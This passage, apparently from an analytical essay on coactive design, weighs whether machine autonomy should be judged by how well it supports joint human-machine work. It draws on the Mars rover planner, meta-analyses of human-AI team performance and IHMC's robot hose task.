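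Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI assistant that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. They took the idea from a December 2023 incident in which a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the assistant might keep changing its recommendation, or the controller might not understand it in time. She could then follow the recommendation blindly or, after several such experiences, stop reading the recommendations.

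An interdependence analysis table might have missed this. If the assistant can usually find a good landing order, its cell as a supporter would be green or yellow, and the designer would provide a way to show its recommendation to the controller. But the table has no column for how that message might fail. Larwood and colleagues' method, by contrast, starts from interactions already in the design, so the analyst has no particular reason to notice that the controller could also help the assistant, for example by telling it about a blocked taxiway.

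The two methods would therefore combine quite well, with the table used to find possible help and the failure analysis used to test it. This is only a suggestion, because Larwood and colleagues illustrated their method with an imaginary system and did not measure whether it found more risks than other methods.

### How far the method has spread

The three requirements have spread further than the table. SafeTeam uses them as a set, and MITRE has themes with the same names, although it may have taken the ideas from elsewhere. The requirements are easier to adopt because an engineer can add "the operator must be able to redirect the system" to an existing list in a minute, while filling in the table takes much longer.

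Most of the people who have developed the table further have ties to its inventors. Jonker helped write both the 2014 method and the Delft extension, and Calvert's charts for humanoid robots came from IHMC, as did the joint activity graphs. (William Lawless, who edited the graph paper for its journal, has a mathematical theory of interdependence that shares the word but belongs to a different research programme.)

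All three groups also removed or reduced the part of the table that covers support. Each had a good reason, but designers use the supporter's columns to record help that is useful but not necessary. Users may find these columns the most laborious part of the method, but they also most clearly distinguish the table from ordinary function allocation.

There is little evidence of measured benefits from outside the founding groups. MITRE's survey could provide some if engineers used it on systems designed in different ways. SafeTeam had feedback from its use cases, but such feedback is more useful for improving a method than for showing that it works. The closest thing to a measured benefit is Verhagen and colleagues' finding that people were more aware of what a talkative robot was doing. That study is also linked to Delft, because Tielman worked on both it and the trust table. The finding supports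 making machines observable, but it doesn't show that designers build better machines by filling in a table.

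## Should autonomy be judged by how well it supports joint activity?

Engineers can adopt the three requirements and still treat independence as the goal, adding a status display and a stop button to a machine that they mainly want to leave alone. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues argued that the goal itself was wrong. They described machines as moving along a path from dependence to independence and then to interdependence. A machine needs some independence to be a useful partner, since one that can't do anything alone has little to contribute. But they saw independence as only a stage on the way, for machines as for people. They asked readers to imagine a completely capable person with no skill at working with anyone else, and to consider how well that person would fit into everyday life. (For the point about people, they cited Stephen Covey's self-help book *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective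 People*.)

Johnson and colleagues used drones as an example. Engineers first had to make a drone fly stably and follow a set route, then decide what it could do without an operator's approval. Johnson and colleagues expected the next problem to be getting several drones to work well as a team with their operators. They wrote that interdependence hardly mattered at the start, but that drones could not reach their full potential without it.

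Their claim is about value as well as history. On this view, a machine's autonomy is worth what it adds to the work of the people and machines that rely on it, so making a robot more independent improves it only if the team does better. The history of drones can't establish this standard. Engineers may have turned to teamwork simply because they had solved flight, and in 2011 the last stage was still a forecast.

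### Does a smarter machine need more teamwork?

Johnson and Vera took the argument to AI researchers in *No AI Is an Island* (2019). They wrote that machines lacked "teaming intelligence", the knowledge, skills and strategy needed to manage interdependence. A hospital robot with this ability would know that a nurse is waiting for a sample, be able to message her, and judge whether the message is worth an interruption.

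Johnson and Vera claimed that the more intelligent a machine is, the more it needs skills for joint activity. They thought smarter machines were usually harder to use, though people tend to assume they will be easier. Pilots, for example, typically train for longer on more advanced airliners.

Johnson and Vera's most striking evidence is the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which its designers automated heavily so that a small crew could concentrate on the mission. It needed about 55 sailors, a third of a frigate's crew, but they had to be more senior and train for 18 months instead of six. Training either crew therefore took about 990 person-months (55 × 18, or 165 × 6). The ship also achieved only about a third of a frigate's mission goals, so on these figures the automation saved neither training nor labour per unit of work. Johnson and Vera blamed designers who had not treated the crew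 as part of the system. However, they had no data on how much effort the designers had put into teamwork and assumed that it was small. The case therefore shows that automation can shift work without reducing it, but not that better support for teamwork would have improved the ship's results.

Later events have undercut two of Johnson and Vera's other examples, Google's self-driving cars, now run by Waymo, and Tesla's. Waymo had planned from early on to do without a driver, while Tesla had built its driver assistance around one. Johnson and Vera thought it significant that Tesla had been selling cars for years when Waymo was not yet a commercial product. Waymo now sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel, and the fatal crashes that Canellas and Haga counted involved Tesla's partly automated cars. People are still part of Waymo's system, since its cars can ask remote staff to help interpret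 a confusing scene, much as Fong's robot did. But Waymo succeeded without the driver that Johnson and Vera thought it should have designed for.

Their other example was "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as one side. In 2019 they reported that average players with computers had sometimes beaten grandmasters. Chess engines have since become so strong that a human partner probably adds nothing to their play.

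In their 2019 letter *The Case for Teamwork*, the collaborative AI specialists Cohen, Grosz, Sidner and Sonenberg objected that they and many others had been making this argument for three decades, citing theories, computer models and empirical work. Johnson and Vera answered that they didn't claim to be first and were writing for engineers and AI researchers who still neglected teamwork in deployed systems. Neither side pursued the question of why engineers would ignore good advice for 30 years. The engineers may have been short-sighted, but they may also have found that making a machine more capable usually helped more than designing it for teamwork.

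### Tasks that are too fast or too far away

Some machines have to act before a person can respond, and others work where nobody can reach them. IHMC's robot, for example, had to balance without its operator's help, so it seems odd to judge the balancing software by how well it supported joint activity.

Johnson and Vera's framework offers a reply because it divides teamwork into three stages: engineers design a system, the team plans a job, and the team carries it out. Cooperation that is impossible during the job may still be possible beforehand. For example, radio delay prevents anyone on Earth from steering the Mars rovers moment by moment, but people can plan the rovers' work in advance.

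In 2002 NASA's Ames Research Center supplied software to plan the rovers' days. An engineer entered all the planned activities and their constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, and pressed a button marked "Plan All". The software then rearranged everything to fit in as much science as possible, so the engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory could hardly check or change the resulting plan. They called the software "the blender", and the mission nearly dropped it before the rovers landed.

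The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. Interface specialists added this, then watched the engineers plan and decided that pinning solved the wrong problem. The engineers only wanted pins because the software kept moving everything. The specialists and the AI team then wrote a new algorithm that still optimised the plan but changed the engineers' arrangement as little as possible. With it, the engineers made plans much faster than anyone had expected, and NASA used the system again on later Mars missions and to schedule astronauts on the International Space Station.

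Johnson and Vera gave no planning times, and their account is partly a report on Vera's own project, since he had led work on the mission's software. It still answers the objection well. The rover worked alone, but people and software depended heavily on each other to decide what it would do. The planner also shows how a machine can be best by its own measure and worse in use. Nobody could describe every constraint to the software exactly as the scientists understood it, so the "optimal" plan was optimal for a slightly different problem.

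However, the reply leaves out steps in which only the robot's own ability matters, such as catching its balance. Joint planning will not keep the robot upright if its software is poor, so for such steps the engineer should judge it by its independence.

### When coordination takes longer than the work

Joint work requires coordination time that a machine working alone would not need. Suppose a programming agent takes 60 minutes to make a change, and its user spends 10 minutes explaining the job and checking the result. Coordination takes 14% of the total. If the agent becomes ten times faster but coordination still takes 10 minutes, the whole job drops from 70 minutes to 16, which is only 4.4 times faster, and coordination now takes 63% of the total.

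The calculation partly supports Johnson and Vera. Once the machine is fast, an engineer gains little by making it faster and much more by shortening the 10-minute check, for example with a clearer summary of the change. But the calculation supports the opposite conclusion equally well, because the quickest way to save the 10 minutes is to skip the check. Whether to shorten the check or skip it depends on how often it catches something and how much harm a missed error would do.

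Johnson and Vera treated this as a matter of strategy. They argued that a good partner knows when to share information and when to stay quiet, and complained that most machines send whatever their engineers chose in advance. By their account, a machine that interrupts too often is a poor teammate, and reducing needless coordination improves teamwork. This is a fair reply, though it means that the best teammate for a routine job may hardly communicate at all.

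### Machines that do better alone

A more serious objection is that people may make a capable machine worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools experimental results to compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together across many tasks. It covers 106 experiments with 370 results, according to MIT Sloan, where the work was done.

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual scores vary). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, and fell short when it was the AI. Combinations also did better on tasks that involved creating content than on other tasks.

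That study mostly covered older kinds of AI, so the same three researchers repeated it for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the experiments, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers and showed nearly the same pattern.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
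|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 included the AI alone |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, −0.35 means that the average combination did about as well as the 36th percentile of the better party working alone. The drop from −0.23 is within the margin of error, so the shortfall may not have grown. Johnson and Vera thought machines lacked skills such as taking instructions, answering questions and explaining themselves. Generative AI is far better at conversation than the older systems, but that by itself doesn't seem to have produced better teams.

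Part of the shortfall comes from the method. If a person and an AI are equally good, and researchers estimate each from 50 trials, the higher of the two averages will overshoot the true value by about 0.08 by chance, which is too little to explain the full −0.35. The comparison with AI alone also depends on fewer than a tenth of the results. The experiments varied widely, so some combinations surely beat both the person and the AI working alone.

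A person working with an AI can do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a person alone would get 70. She reviews the AI's answers, corrects three of its ten mistakes, and changes nine of its 90 right answers to wrong ones, so the pair scores 84. To match the AI's score, she would have to correct as many answers as she spoiled, even though there are nine right answers for every mistake.

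Johnson and colleagues could reply that these pairs were badly designed. A person who can't tell which answers are doubtful will overrule good ones, which is a failure of observability. Some of the 2026 results fit this reply. People gained more when the AI's answers came with explanations, although explanations had no clear effect on how the pair compared with the better party alone. Combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This result is awkward for coactive design, because function allocation recommends dividing up the work. Vaccaro and colleagues called these findings exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

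Another exception comes from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two made different mistakes. If two doctors are each right on 80% of cases, an AI is right on 85%, and their errors are unrelated, at least two of the three will be right on 91% of cases. In the study, the doctors and AI models worked separately, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. Klein and colleagues would call this parallel work, so the groups gained from having different members without any joint activity.

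The experiments usually give people a short, well-defined task, so software development inside AI companies is a better guide to the long-term use of capable agents. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But in an interview published a month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

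The 88% figure shows that interdependence can persist after a machine has taken over most of the taskwork, but not that people improved the machine's results. "Steer or contribute" could cover anything from a one-line instruction to half the code, and nobody has published how the same changes would have turned out without a person. Company rules about who approves what may also explain some of the involvement.

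Johnson and colleagues' standard sensibly implies that a good design leaves the person out of a step if the team gets the best results when she stays out of it, as IHMC did with balancing. She may still set the goal and decide what to do with the result. Sometimes she should also be able to stop or overrule the machine, even though this reduces accuracy somewhat, because she is accountable for the outcome. Her accountability is a good reason to support joint activity, but measures of team performance don't include it.

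### The hose row, thirteen years later

In 2013 IHMC left hose recognition to the operator because it expected that software would never match a person at it. That forecast now looks doubtful, because current vision software can pick out an object in an image from a short description, such as "the end of the hose", without special training on that hose. Both the software and the operator will do worse in smoke or bad light.

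With such software, the robot's cell for recognising the hose would change from red to yellow, or to green for an ordinary hose in good light. The cells for the rest of the job would change less evenly.

| What one party needed from the other in 2013 | With current vision software |
|---|---|
| The robot needed the operator to mark where the hose was | It no longer needs this |
| The operator needed video to find the hose | She needs it only to check the software's choice |
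| The operator decided which object to use | She still decides, though she could do it in words |
| The operator corrected the robot's drifting estimate of its position by moving the virtual hose | The software can do this whenever the hose is in view |
| The operator checked the grasp from a movable viewpoint | No change, because the hand still hides the hose |

A soft interdependence replaces the hard one in recognition, since the operator might catch a wrong choice. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long it takes, how often the software is wrong, and how much time a mistake wastes. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds, always catches a mistake, and saves the four minutes that a wrong hose would waste. The check saves time overall only if the software is wrong more than once in 24 attempts. If a wrong choice would ruin a 30-minute attempt, that threshold falls to once in 180. Better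 software can therefore remove the case for teamwork from one row, and a designer who follows coactive design should then drop the check.

But removing the operator's part may also make errors harder for her to notice. When she dragged the virtual hose into place, she had to look closely at the scene, and she could later see any drift from the virtual hose's position on the screen. If the software does the aligning and the screen no longer shows the result, she will probably discover an error only when the hand closes on nothing. The team should keep displaying the virtual hose and let her move it, even if she seldom does.

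Of the dependencies in the table, the robot's reliance on people for goals will last longest. In the competition there was one hose, and everybody knew its purpose. A damaged plant may have three, and the robot might recognize all of them without knowing which one the fire crew wants. Better recognition wouldn't solve this, although a robot that can read the plant's drawings might rarely need to ask.

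### Could the claim be false?

Johnson and Vera wrote that the need for teaming always arises as a technology matures, and gave the Roomba as an example. The original vacuum cleaner bumped around at random. The later 980 model mapped the room, returned to its charger when the battery ran low and then resumed where it had stopped. It also sent its owner a map of what it had cleaned and a message when it finished, estimated how long a job would take, and let the owner schedule it. Johnson and Vera classed these features as observability, predictability and directability.

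The claim that autonomy should be judged by how well it supports joint activity is most informative when support and independence compete for the same money, time or processing power. It then implies that, once a machine is reasonably capable, engineers will usually gain more by making it a better partner than by making it more independent. This could be false, and probably is in chess, but it seems to have been true for the planner on the Mars mission. Weaker versions of the claim give engineers little guidance. Few would dispute that, of two equally capable machines, the one that is easier to work with is better. And if a message that the floor is clean counts as teamwork, it is hard to think of a useful machine that doesn't support joint activity.

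To test it, researchers have to measure support for joint activity separately from the team's results. Otherwise, they would call any successful machine a good partner. Johnson and colleagues provided a starting point in their 2015 paper on the RT4T testbed, which sorts measures of teamwork by when researchers take them. Applied to the hose, their scheme looks like this:

| When | What to measure | What it indicates |
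|---|---|---|
| Design time | How many ways the team has to find the hose, and how accurate each one is | Adaptability potential, the room to do the work in different ways |
| Run time | Whether the team notices a wrong choice, and how soon it switches to another method | Resilience, the ability to recognise trouble and change course |
| After the activity | Time, failures and workload over a range of conditions | Robustness, the ability to stay effective when conditions vary |

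Johnson and colleagues used an example of two robots to illustrate why the later measures need the earlier ones. Both robots complete a course in five minutes, but the first has half the top speed of the second, and the second has made several bad route choices. An engineer should therefore fix the first robot's motors and the second robot's navigation.

The same reasoning applies to people and AI. A designer can see from a score of 84 that a pair did worse than the AI's 90, but not whether the person missed mistakes or changed good answers for the worse. Run-time measures, such as how often the person overruled the AI and how often that was right, would show the designer which problem to fix. The experiments pooled in the two meta-analyses compared performance after the activity, so they show that combinations often fall short but reveal much less about why.

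A direct test would compare two improvements to the same machine that take about the same effort. One group of engineers might spend a month making hose recognition more accurate, while another spends a month helping the operator spot and correct wrong choices. Researchers would first use the design-time measures to confirm that each group had made the change it intended, and then compare the human-machine teams' results. They would have to repeat this for machines at several levels of ability, because the claim is about what engineers should do once a machine is capable. If the extra accuracy kept producing better team results as the software improved, independence would be the better goal for that task.

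Resilience during a run is the hardest thing to measure. Researchers can use the design to count the ways a team could find a hose, and they can time a run with a stopwatch, but to score resilience they must decide what the team should have noticed and when. In a simulator they can introduce a fault at a known moment and measure how long the team takes to respond, but in real work they don't know how many problems the team missed.
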